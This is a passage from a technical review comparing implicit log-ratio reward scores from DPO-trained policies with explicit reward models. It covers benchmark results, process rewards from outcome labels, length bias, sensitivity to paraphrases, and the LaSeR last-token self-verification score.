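Testing a score on a fixed set of answers also can't show what happens once a policy trains on that score. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and Pan and colleagues point out that training moves the policy further and further from the reward model's training data. The beam search on Reddit summaries had a similar problem when it kept too many partial texts.

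### Preference-trained policies against explicit reward models

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the whole-answer score with explicit reward models trained from the same starting models on the same preference pairs. They used three starting models and three datasets: HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where people chose the preferred answers, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose them. They trained each model on one dataset at a time, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO, and tested both versions on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The table averages pairwise accuracy over the three training datasets.

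| Starting model | Same dataset, whole-answer score | Same dataset, explicit model | Other datasets, whole-answer score | Other datasets, explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

Neither method was better overall on pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, but the explicit model won more than 90% on the other datasets. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the whole-answer score was less accurate than the explicit model by 3 points on average and by 7 at most.

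In one of those settings, Lin and colleagues kept the task and changed only the source texts, from Reddit posts to news articles. In another, they kept the prompts and changed only the answers, using new ones written by Llama 3 models. The whole-answer score did worse both times. One proposed cause is that the score, a log-ratio, depends on an answer's exact wording.

The gap between the methods is smaller than either one's drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data, which is about 13 points for the whole-answer score and 10 for the explicit models. The explicit models were not always more accurate. After training on Chatbot Arena, for example, Gemma-2B's log-ratios were about a point more accurate than the explicit model on two of the other datasets. The training data consisted of preferences about chat and summaries, so the experiments provide little evidence about verifying mathematics or code.

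Lin and colleagues also tested the scores in training. They started from a DPO-trained Gemma-2B, sampled eight answers to each new prompt, used a score to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO again on these pairs. After two rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's scores, but only to 11.1% with the log-ratio. The test used only one small model, but the result suggests that a modest difference in ranking accuracy can matter a good deal when a policy trains on the score.

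### Results on reward benchmarks

For *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) collected 2,985 preference pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, and added test sets from older preference datasets at half weight. They evaluated more than 80 models. Many were chat models trained with DPO, which they scored by log-ratio. The table shows two of the best DPO-trained policies and two of the best explicit reward models.

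| Model | Overall | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Older preference sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B), explicit | 89.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| FsfairX (8B), explicit | 83.6 | 65.1 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| StableLM 2 Chat (12B), DPO | 77.4 | 55.5 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| Tülu 2 (70B), DPO | 76.1 | 60.5 | 74.1 | 52.8 |

The DPO policies are larger but less accurate overall. On the older preference sets they do about as well as guessing, and Lambert and colleagues conclude that DPO models fail to generalise to such data. However, the models differ in starting point, data and purpose, since developers built the chat models to converse well, not to grade. Lin and colleagues' experiment controls for the starting model and the data, so it is better evidence about the method. On RewardBench, the whole-answer score from their Gemma-2B models was 6 to 7 points behind after training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF,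 but 4 points ahead after training on Chatbot Arena.

StableLM's reasoning result is the third highest among the 20 leading models, but it may not show that the model's score can verify answers. The mathematics pairs compare a human reference solution with a model's wrong solution, so a score could do well on them by recognising human writing, without checking the mathematics.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *RM-Bench* by having GPT-4o write both answers. In the chat pairs, they insert a factual error into a correct answer. In mathematics and code, they sample several answers and use known solutions or unit tests to find a correct one and a wrong one. They then produce each answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which allows nine comparisons per prompt. The hard pairs, on which neither the endogenous reward nor the Skywork reward model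 did better than guessing, compare a plainer correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one.

Unlike Lambert and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that DPO models did better than comparable explicit reward models. The way Liu and colleagues built their answer pairs may explain part of the difference. Both answers in a pair come from the same source and, when the styles match, have nearly the same length. The concise mathematics answers, for example, average 319 tokens if correct and 321 if wrong. The score therefore has to detect a difference in content, and differences in length or authorship are unlikely to distort it. Whether the whole-answer score beats an explicit model thus depends on the test data. All three studies date from 2024 and tested models that are now old.

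### Step scores from outcome labels

A process reward model grades each step of a solution, which normally requires a label for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from a log-ratio trained only on whether the final answer is correct. They define the reward of a complete answer as its whole-answer score, $r_\theta(y) = \beta \log (\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$, and prove that the score of a partial answer is a kind of average over its possible continuations:

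$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

In the earlier example with two methods and β = 0.5, choosing the reliable method scored 0.238. A right result then brought the total to 0.283 and a wrong one brought it to −0.717, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the reference model. For these totals, the formula gives 0.238, which is between their probability-weighted average of 0.183 and their maximum of 0.283. A step's score is the change in the formula's value over that step, which equals β times the log-ratio of the step's tokens.

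The formula holds for any policy and any training loss, because it requires only that the probabilities of all continuations add up to one. The step scores therefore reflect correctness only to the extent that training on the labels made $r_\theta$ accurate.

To train the score, Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked them against the known answers. Starting from the same model, with β at 0.05, they tried four losses. DPO and NCA (noise contrastive alignment) use pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, while KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) and cross-entropy use single labelled solutions. With a label $\ell$ of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the cross-entropy loss is

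$$\mathcal{L} = -\ell \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y)\big) - (1-\ell)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r_\theta(y))\big)$$

This loss places the boundary between correct and incorrect at zero for every problem, which a loss on pairs doesn't do. However, the policy's probabilities must still add up to one. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, then even with perfect training, correct solutions can score at most β ln 2 on average, which is only 0.035 above the boundary. The sigmoid turns that into 0.51, although the label is 1. This limit follows from the formula; Yuan and colleagues don't discuss it.

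Yuan and colleagues tested the scores by best-of-N selection on MATH-500, using solutions from three models and N of 4, 16 and 64. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The second column of the table averages the nine results, and all values are percentages of problems solved.

| How the solution was selected | Average | Mistral-7B, best of 64 | Llama-70B, best of 4 | Llama-70B, best of 64 |
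|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution | 39.1 | 9.6 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Log-probability, untrained Llama-8B | 45.8 | 18.4 | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 50.4 | 28.8 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| Log-ratio, NCA | 49.4 | 28.0 | 69.0 | 71.6 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.0 | 70.6 | 67.2 |
| Log-ratio, KTO | 45.7 | 18.6 | 72.6 | 67.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on step labels | 47.8 | 26.8 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
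| Skywork explicit reward model | 46.8 | 23.4 | 70.4 | 72.0 |

The log-ratio trained with DPO has the best average, ahead of a process reward model that Yuan and colleagues trained on the same problems with step labels. But more than half of the log-ratio's gain over a single solution doesn't depend on their labels. Selecting by Llama-8B's log-probabilities before DPO training already raises the average by 6.7 points, and the training adds another 4.6. The log-ratio trained with KTO does no better than Llama-8B before training.

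When cross-entropy and KTO scores were used to choose among the 70B model's solutions, accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew. More candidates should help an accurate score, so the larger sets must contain more wrong solutions that these scores rate too highly. Both scores did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no grader. Accuracy was higher than with majority voting when the scores of all solutions with the same final answer were added up and the answer with the highest total was chosen.

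The method's clearest advantage is that it needs little computation. Math-Shepherd labels a step by sampling several continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer, so a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 extra samples. Collecting this data and training on it took about 39 times as much computation as training the log-ratio with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also gave a useful score with only one solution per problem, whereas DPO needs both a correct and an incorrect solution and did poorly with two solutions per problem. Adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems, and adding chat or code data didn't help. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't help either, though Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels are noisy and that another training method might make better use of them.

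The reference model also contributes little here. Removing it from both training and scoring gave an average of 50.3%, almost the same as before. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reference model, which had already been through preference training, itself gives good steps a high probability, so dividing by that probability removes useful information. This finding is a problem for the theory, which identifies the reward with the log-ratio, not the log-probability. But omitting the reference model saves computation. With both models, scoring took 142% as long as generation when an 8B model wrote the solutions and 22% as long when a 70B model did, although this comparison is rough because the two tasks used different software.

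A more serious problem is that DPO and cross-entropy training made the model much worse at solving problems. Llama-8B solved 45.2% of MATH-500 before training, but only 25.8% after DPO and 28.6% after cross-entropy. Only the KTO version improved, to 46.6%, and it was the worst grader. Yang and colleagues cite later work that found similar damage, and they attribute it to the missing normalising constant, because a policy can't match the reward with its log-ratio alone when the two differ by β log Z. A developer would have to keep the grader separate from the model that solves the problems, and would lose the saving that made self-grading attractive.

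*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several later methods that also avoid step labels, and other researchers have used log-ratio step scores in online training. Yuan and colleagues tested their scores by using them to select complete solutions. They didn't compare the scores with human judgements of individual steps, so it remains unclear whether a low score marks the step that contains the mistake.

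### Length bias

Yang and colleagues illustrate how strongly the whole-answer score depends on length, using 32 solutions by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B to one problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They plot the running sum of the log-ratios over each solution, with Qwen2.5-7B as the reference model and without multiplying by β. The sums rise with length for both correct and incorrect solutions and reach several hundred. Since wrong solutions are usually longer, a ranking by this score would tend to favour them.

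The size of these sums doesn't fit the theory. If a policy is optimal for rewards of 0 and 1, the log-ratios of a correct and an incorrect answer differ by 1/β, and no answer's log-ratio can exceed 1/β, whatever its length. When β is 0.1, 1/β is 10. A log-ratio of 500 would require a β of 0.002 or less.

The model's training explains the mismatch. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained it with PPO on a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. Adding the penalty to the 7B model slowed training and lowered accuracy. Because the penalty's weight, β, was zero, the plot doesn't test the formula that links the log-ratio to the reward, but it suggests that other models trained without the penalty may show the same mismatch.

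The summed log-ratio would grow somewhat with length under any policy. At each position, the average log-ratio over the tokens the policy might write is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The sum over the policy's own answers therefore rises with length on average, whether or not the answers are correct. A KL penalty discourages this growth, and at the optimum the total stays below 1/β. Without the penalty, Hu and colleagues' policy could change its style on thousands of tokens without being penalized, and each change adds to the sum.

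For text that the reference model wrote, the average has the opposite sign, as the section on single tokens showed for DPO's chosen answers, so long answers tend to score lower. The direction of the length bias therefore depends on which model wrote the answers. In mathematics, where wrong solutions are often longer, the score may favour wrong solutions when the policy wrote the answers and shorter, correct ones when the reference model did. Testing on the reference model's answers would then make the score look better at judging content than it is.

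A correlation between score and length doesn't by itself show bias, because even a perfect grader would give longer solutions lower scores on average if they were more often wrong. A proper test would compare correct and incorrect solutions of similar length. Yang and colleagues' plot shows the growth for a single problem but doesn't measure how accurately the score ranks solutions.

### Corrections for length

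The simplest correction is to divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens. If the policy is exactly optimal and rewards are 0 and 1, correct answers still rank above wrong ones, because correct answers have positive scores, wrong ones have negative scores, and division doesn't change the sign. But when both scores have the same sign, as often happens after DPO, division can reverse the ranking. For example, if a correct answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of −200 and a wrong one of 300 tokens has −300, the correct answer ranks higher before division but lower after it, at −2 per token against −1.

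Averaging also can't recover a small signal from a large drift. A log-ratio of 500 over 5,000 tokens is 0.1 per token. Even if the reward added the full 10 that theory predicts at β = 0.1, that would be only 0.002 per token, so a 2% difference in average drift between two solutions could hide it.

Yuan and colleagues score a solution by its lowest-scoring step. This avoids adding up the whole answer, but the score still depends on length in another way, because a solution with more steps has more chances of a low score. If step scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of 5 would on average be 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 20 would be 1.87 below, so longer solutions would score lower on average even if every step were equally good. Yuan and colleagues report no results for the sum or the average of the step scores, so we don't know how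 this choice affected their accuracies.

Liu and colleagues match the style of the two answers, which corrects the test rather than the score. Tests of explicit reward models need this control too. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an explicit model scored a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48, a version with one wrong word at 4.47, and a longer version with the same error at 4.66.

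## Why whole-answer scores misjudge reworded answers

Lin and colleagues found that the whole-answer score is less accurate than an explicit reward model on unfamiliar data, possibly because it depends on exact wording. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) examine this explanation with proofs and controlled experiments. They train both kinds of model from the same network, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The only difference is that the explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the answer, while the other uses the log-ratios of the answer's tokens.

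### Whether grading requires the ability to solve

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can grade answers without being able to write them. Their result counts against another explanation for the misjudgments, which is that the whole-answer score is harder to learn. Training raises the score of a correct answer by making the policy more likely to write it, so it may seem that the policy has to learn to solve the problem. An explicit model only has to recognise a correct solution, which is often easier. According to Razin and colleagues, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses this difference in difficulty, the generation–verification gap, to explain why DPO usually gives worse policies than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. They accept that the gap may affect how good a policy's own answers are.

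Their first theorem shows that a policy can provide a score that places every correct answer to a problem at least δ above every incorrect one, even if its chance of answering correctly is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. The proof uses the optimal policy from the whole-answer derivation, with a reward of δ for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, and β and δ are both 0.1. The policy then solves it fewer than three times in a billion attempts, yet its log-ratios rank every correct answer above every wrong one. This is possible because a log-ratio measures the relative change in a probability, and that change can be large even when the probability is tiny.

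The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training on a limited set of pairs will find it. The policy in the proof multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, regardless of wording, so training would have to generalize from the wordings in the data to all the others.

Razin and colleagues also tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one in large graphs. The researchers generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, each with ten vertices and at least one Hamiltonian cycle, and paired a valid route with an invalid one for each graph. They then trained Pythia-1B as both kinds of grader.

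On the test graphs, the whole-answer score ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. The policy behind the whole-answer score wrote one answer for each training and test graph, and none of the 1,200 answers was a valid cycle, so its true success rate is probably below about 0.25%. Other graph sizes and training settings gave similar results.

This is good evidence that a grader need not be able to solve the task. However, the task also suits a token-by-token score, because every invalid route contains at least one step between two unconnected vertices, and the policy can reduce the probability of that step. An error in a mathematical argument may have no such fixed position, and the same argument can be worded in many ways, whereas these routes are only lists of numbers.

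### How training on one answer changes the scores of others

To find what causes the difference in accuracy, Razin and colleagues calculate how one training step on one pair changes the score of another answer. They simplify the problem by freezing the network's hidden states, so training changes only the explicit model's linear layer or, for the whole-answer score, the output weight vectors that turn a hidden state into logits.

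Suppose that the training pair has chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ to prompt $x$. The explicit score of another answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h_{\bar x,\bar y} \cdot \big(h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of an answer, η is the learning rate, and $g$ is a positive weight that is larger if the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The score rises if the hidden state of $\bar y$ is more closely aligned with that of the chosen answer than with that of the rejected one. The formula contains the answers' hidden states but not their tokens. Since hidden states often encode meaning, an answer in entirely different words can benefit from the training step.

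The whole-answer score behaves differently. In an example with one-token answers, a prompt asks whether a statement is true, and the possible answers are "yes", "sure", "no" and "nope". In the training pair, "yes" is the chosen answer and "no" the rejected one. The step adds a multiple of the prompt's hidden state to the output weights of "yes" and subtracts the same multiple from those of "no", leaving the weights of "sure" and "nope" unchanged. The table assumes that this raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. The hidden states are invented, and the explicit model starts with a score of 0 for every token.

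| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio | Hidden state after the answer | New explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| sure | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.45 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.45 | (−1, 0) | −1.0 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.45 | (−0.8, 0.2) | −0.8 |

The log-ratio of "sure" has fallen, although "sure" means the same as the chosen answer. It now equals the log-ratio of "nope", so both answers get the same score. Because the probabilities must add up to one, when a token becomes more likely, its synonyms lose probability as well as its opposites. A policy that was optimal for a reward of 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement would give "yes" and "sure" the same log-ratio, but this training step makes their log-ratios differ.

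For longer answers, the change in the whole-answer score is a sum over all pairs of positions, one in the new answer and one in a training answer. Each term is the product of the two hidden states' alignment and a coefficient that depends on the tokens. If the tokens are $a$ and $b$, and $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the policy's next-token distributions at their positions, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - \pi_b(a) - \pi_a(b) + \sum_v \pi_a(v)\,\pi_b(v)$$

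The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. With the starting probabilities from the table at both positions, ρ is 0.5 if both tokens are "yes" and −0.4 if one is "yes" and the other is "sure". Terms for the chosen answer have a plus sign in the sum, so similar hidden states help an answer where its tokens match the chosen answer's but can hurt it where they differ.

The coefficient is most likely to be negative when each token is likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Raising the score of a chosen answer can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase, and lowering the score of a rejected answer can raise the score of a paraphrase.

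### What the second theorem proves

Razin and colleagues prove a theorem from this analysis under strict assumptions. They assume that the hidden states are frozen, every training answer is one token long, both methods can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small enough. They then test both scores on pairs of one-token answers not seen in training.

The whole-answer score is exactly 50% accurate on these pairs at every stage of training. Training never changes the output weights of an unseen token, so the two unseen tokens in a pair, such as "sure" and "nope" in the example, always have the same log-ratio. Razin and colleagues count each tie as half correct.

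The explicit model can do better because it converges to the direction in hidden-state space that separates the chosen training answers from the rejected ones by the widest margin. After enough training, it correctly ranks every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any such pairs exist. If the network represents "sure" and "nope" in a way unrelated to agreement, the explicit model also fails.

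In practice, most tokens in an English answer have appeared somewhere in the training data, and training changes the whole network. Changes to the hidden states can then carry information from one wording to another, even in the whole-answer score. Razin and colleagues note that the theory still applies with extra terms, which are hard to interpret, and they rely on experiments to show that these terms don't remove the effect. They also cite a result by Im and Li that, under similar assumptions, whole-answer scores can generalise well to new prompts if the answers are the same as in training, so the theoretical weakness is specific to new wordings.

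### A test with four reworded answers

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts from the Persona dataset that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". The agreeing answers were always the chosen ones. The researchers trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts, updating all the parameters, and then tested them on reworded answers. The new agreeing answers were "My response would be certainly" and "My response would be absolutely". The new disagreeing answers began with "I lean toward".

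| Answers | Prompts | Explicit model | Whole-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Reworded | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

The whole-answer score ranked nearly every reworded pair incorrectly, on both training and new prompts. A score that had learned nothing about the new wordings would rank about half of the pairs correctly. Razin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the learning dynamics, in which raising the scores of chosen answers can lower the scores of their paraphrases.

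The wording of the paraphrases probably made the reversal more severe. Both new agreeing answers begin with "My", which only disagreeing answers did in the training data, so training would have lowered the probability of that opening. This still supports the account, because it means the score followed a word instead of the meaning. But other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 50%, and the test used only two for each side.

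The explicit model succeeded largely because the network already represented agreement and disagreement differently, so the preference labels only had to indicate which was better. Razin and colleagues computed the widest-margin direction from the hidden states before any reward training, and it ranked all the reworded pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models. The test is also easy in one respect, since an agreeing answer is better for every prompt and a grader can succeed without reading the statement.

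### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison on more realistic data with six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of training runs used 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback, and the other used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. The two methods fitted the training data about equally well, with over 99% accuracy.

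For the chat models, GPT-4.1 rewrote the test answers with as little overlap in wording as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and judged 39 valid. For the mathematics models, they treated the mathematics pairs in RewardBench as a change of wording within the same subject. They also tested each set of models on other subjects. The table gives average pairwise accuracy over the six models, with three training runs each.

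| Training data | Test data | Explicit model | Whole-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, original answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

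On paraphrased chat answers, the explicit model was better in all 18 comparisons, with an average accuracy of 68.7% against 57.9%. It was also better in all 18 on the original test answers. Razin and colleagues attribute both results to wording, because the original test answers are also worded differently from the training answers.

However, rewriting the answers didn't widen the gap much. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the whole-answer score's by 6.7, while translation into French lowered them by 10.7 and 3.0 points respectively. The whole-answer score had less accuracy to lose, since it started only 14.6 points above chance, but these figures don't directly show that it is more sensitive to the same rewording. Sensitivity to wording could explain its lower accuracy on the original test answers, but so could other weaknesses. Paraphrasing the training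 answers would be a cleaner test, because both methods ranked nearly all of the original training pairs correctly.

The gap is largest for mathematics models on RewardBench, where the whole-answer score does little better than guessing. But those pairs may be a poor test of checking mathematics, because a score can do well on them by recognising human writing. An explicit model trained on only 1,000 pairs reached 98.8%, higher than on held-out pairs from its own training dataset. It may well have used a feature of style common to both datasets. The whole-answer score also ranked the same RewardBench pairs much better after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on mathematics (51.5%), which would be strange if it measured whether the mathematics was right.

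### Where the whole-answer score does better

After training on chat, the whole-answer score beat the explicit model on other subjects by an average of 10 points. Most of this lead came from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where it scored 73.7% and the explicit model 51.3%. It also led on code, by 83.0% to 75.4%, while the two were equal on RewardMATH at about 59%. After training on mathematics, the whole-answer score led on code by 74.0% to 60.4%, but both methods did slightly worse than guessing on the chat data.

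Sensitivity to wording doesn't explain these leads. Razin and colleagues suggest that other factors also affect generalisation, and leave the cause to future work. So an explicit model is the safer choice for grading familiar tasks in new words, but the whole-answer score may be better for a new subject.

They also tested two other explanations on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found support for neither. The first was that the whole-answer score uses the hidden states at every position, which might be less informative than the one at the end. An explicit model that used the answer's average hidden state behaved much like the ordinary explicit model. The second was that the reference model caused the pattern, but the pattern remained when they removed that model from the whole-answer score. Changing the learning rate or β made no difference to the pattern either.

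The explicit models also separated the two answers in a pair more widely, relative to the overall spread of their scores. On the original chat answers, the average separation was 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the whole-answer score. This matters for training because small differences between rewards slow down reinforcement learning, as Razin and colleagues proved in earlier work.

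### Related findings from 2026

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar weakness in step scores computed from log-ratios. Citing a theoretical analysis, it states that these scores can fit the training data as well as explicit process reward models but often generalise poorly. It attributes the poor generalisation to the difficulty of dividing one outcome label among many tokens, which makes the individual scores noisy. Razin and colleagues propose a different cause, and both could operate at once.

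Rewording also affects models that predict a reward directly. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that judge a robot's progress on a task from a recording and a written instruction. Their predictions change when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Averaging the predictions over several paraphrases reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and requires running the model several times for each judgement.

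Training the models to give similar predictions for all paraphrases of an instruction worked better. It substantially improved consistency and accuracy without adding computation when the model is in use. A developer could try the same method on the whole-answer score by penalising differences between the log-ratios of paraphrased answers. This would require reliable paraphrases, and the benefit might not carry over because the robot experiments reworded the instruction, not the answer.

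### Scores read from "Yes" or another single token

Razin and colleagues also trained the kind of grader that Zhang and colleagues use, in which the model is asked whether an answer is correct and the probability of "Yes" is the score. This score is a token probability, like the terms of the whole-answer score, but in the experiments it behaved like an explicit model's score. It ranked all the reworded Persona answers correctly. After training on chat, its accuracy on the paraphrased answers was 66.7%, close to the explicit model's 68.7% and well above the whole-answer score's 57.9%. After training on mathematics, its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs was 91.8%, compared with 51.5% for the whole-answer score.

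The formula for ρ explains the similarity. When the score comes from "Yes", the scored token is the same after every answer, so the new answer and the chosen training answer always match at that position. The coefficient for a chosen answer is then never negative, so training on it can't lower the score of another answer with a similar hidden state. The words of the answer affect the score only through the hidden state, as in an explicit model. The effect of rewording therefore depends on which tokens a score uses, not on whether it comes from probabilities.

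The last-token score has the same property, because it reads the same preselected token after every solution. Neither Razin and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues calculate its learning dynamics, but the same method applies. With frozen hidden states and no class weights, one step of the squared-error loss on a solution $y$ with reward $r$ changes the score of another solution by approximately

$$\Delta s(\bar x,\bar y) \approx 2\eta\,\beta_v^2\,\big(r - s(x,y)\big)\,(1 + c)\; h_{\bar x,\bar y} \cdot h_{x,y}$$

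Here $c$ is the probability that two tokens drawn from the policy, one after each solution, are the same, so $1 + c$ lies between 1 and 2. The probability of the chosen token is small enough to ignore. If a correct solution scores too low, the step raises its score and that of every solution whose hidden state points in a similar direction, whatever its wording. This agrees with the earlier finding that the last-token score is almost a linear function of the hidden state.

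We should therefore expect the last-token score to handle new wordings about as well as an explicit model. This prediction is based on theory and tests of a related score, since Razin and colleagues didn't test LaSeR. Wording can still affect the score, because rewriting an answer can change the hidden state, and even the explicit models lost accuracy on paraphrases.

The similarity to explicit models could be a disadvantage on a new subject. After training on chat, the "Yes" models scored 49.7% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, no better than guessing and 24 points below the whole-answer score. LaSeR trains its score on mathematics problems, so its accuracy on other subjects needs a separate test.

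## The last-token score tested against external reward models

The last-token score behaves almost like an explicit reward model built into the policy, so it should grade about as accurately as a separate reward model trained on the same labels. Yang and colleagues' experiments support this for mathematics, but on general questions their score separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than guessing.

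### Training runs

Yang and colleagues trained OctoThinker-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems with known answers. They trained one copy of each model with ordinary GRPO and another with LaSeR.

LaSeR training has up to three stages. OctoThinker and Qwen begin with 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, because they solve few problems at first (OctoThinker averages 2%). Open-Reasoner-Zero skips this stage. The next 200 steps add the squared-error loss that teaches the policy to score its solutions. After that, the score also contributes to the reward for the solutions:

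$$A = 0.9\,A_{\text{checker}} + 0.1\,A_{\text{score}}$$

Both terms are GRPO advantages, one computed from the checker's rewards and the other from the last-token scores. The second term is omitted for any group whose scores have a standard deviation below 0.1, because dividing by such a small number would amplify noise.

The tests use five benchmarks: MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the competitions AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Each model grades its own solutions. Verification F1 excludes solutions without a final answer because they are obviously incomplete.

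### Verdicts from prompting and from the score

The table shows averages across the benchmarks. OctoThinker's averages exclude AIME because the model solved too few problems there. The last row shows the results of repeating the Open-Reasoner-Zero experiment with PPO instead of GRPO.

| Starting model | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, LaSeR | F1, ordinary training | F1, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
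| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, PPO | 43.8% | 44.6% | 33.2 | 80.3 |

The rise in F1 is large, but the two columns measure different things. The models with ordinary training have no last-token score, so Yang and colleagues prompt them to write an evaluation of the solution and then a 0 or a 1. Nothing in their training rewarded accurate verdicts, whereas LaSeR received a label for every solution it scored in training. The comparison shows that training on labels helps a great deal. Showing that reading a token is better than writing a verdict would require a comparison with a model trained to write verdicts.

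The prompted verdicts also change erratically. On MATH-500, before further training, 79.6% of Open-Reasoner-Zero's verdicts were right but its F1 was only 26.7, which implies that it accepted about 84% of its wrong solutions. After GRPO, 52.9% of its verdicts were right and its F1 was 57.1, which implies that it rejected about half of its correct solutions.

With LaSeR, the same model's verdicts on MATH-500 were 90.1% accurate, with an F1 of 87.2, so it must have rejected about 9% of correct solutions and accepted about 17% of wrong ones. Its error rate on wrong answers is between those of the rule-based checker and the language-model verifier described in the introduction, although the solutions came from different models.

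The gains in problem-solving are much smaller and less certain. MATH-500 accuracy is based on 1,000 solutions, giving a standard error of roughly one point, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They suggest that the gains might come from better calibration helping the model learn and from the score making the reward more detailed. When they kept the extra loss but left the score out of the reward, accuracy was higher than with GRPO by 1.6 points for OctoThinker and 0.4 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, but 0.7 lower for Qwen. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that verification training alone improved problem-solving, but LaSeR's results are too mixed to confirm the same effect there.

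### Comparison with separate reward models

The test most relevant to replacing a verifier compares the last-token score with separate reward models on the same solutions. The table shows verification F1 on solutions from Open-Reasoner-Zero after LaSeR training.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Reward model on the same backbone (7B) | Last-token score (7B) |
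|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 56.3 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 42.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.1 | 79.7 |
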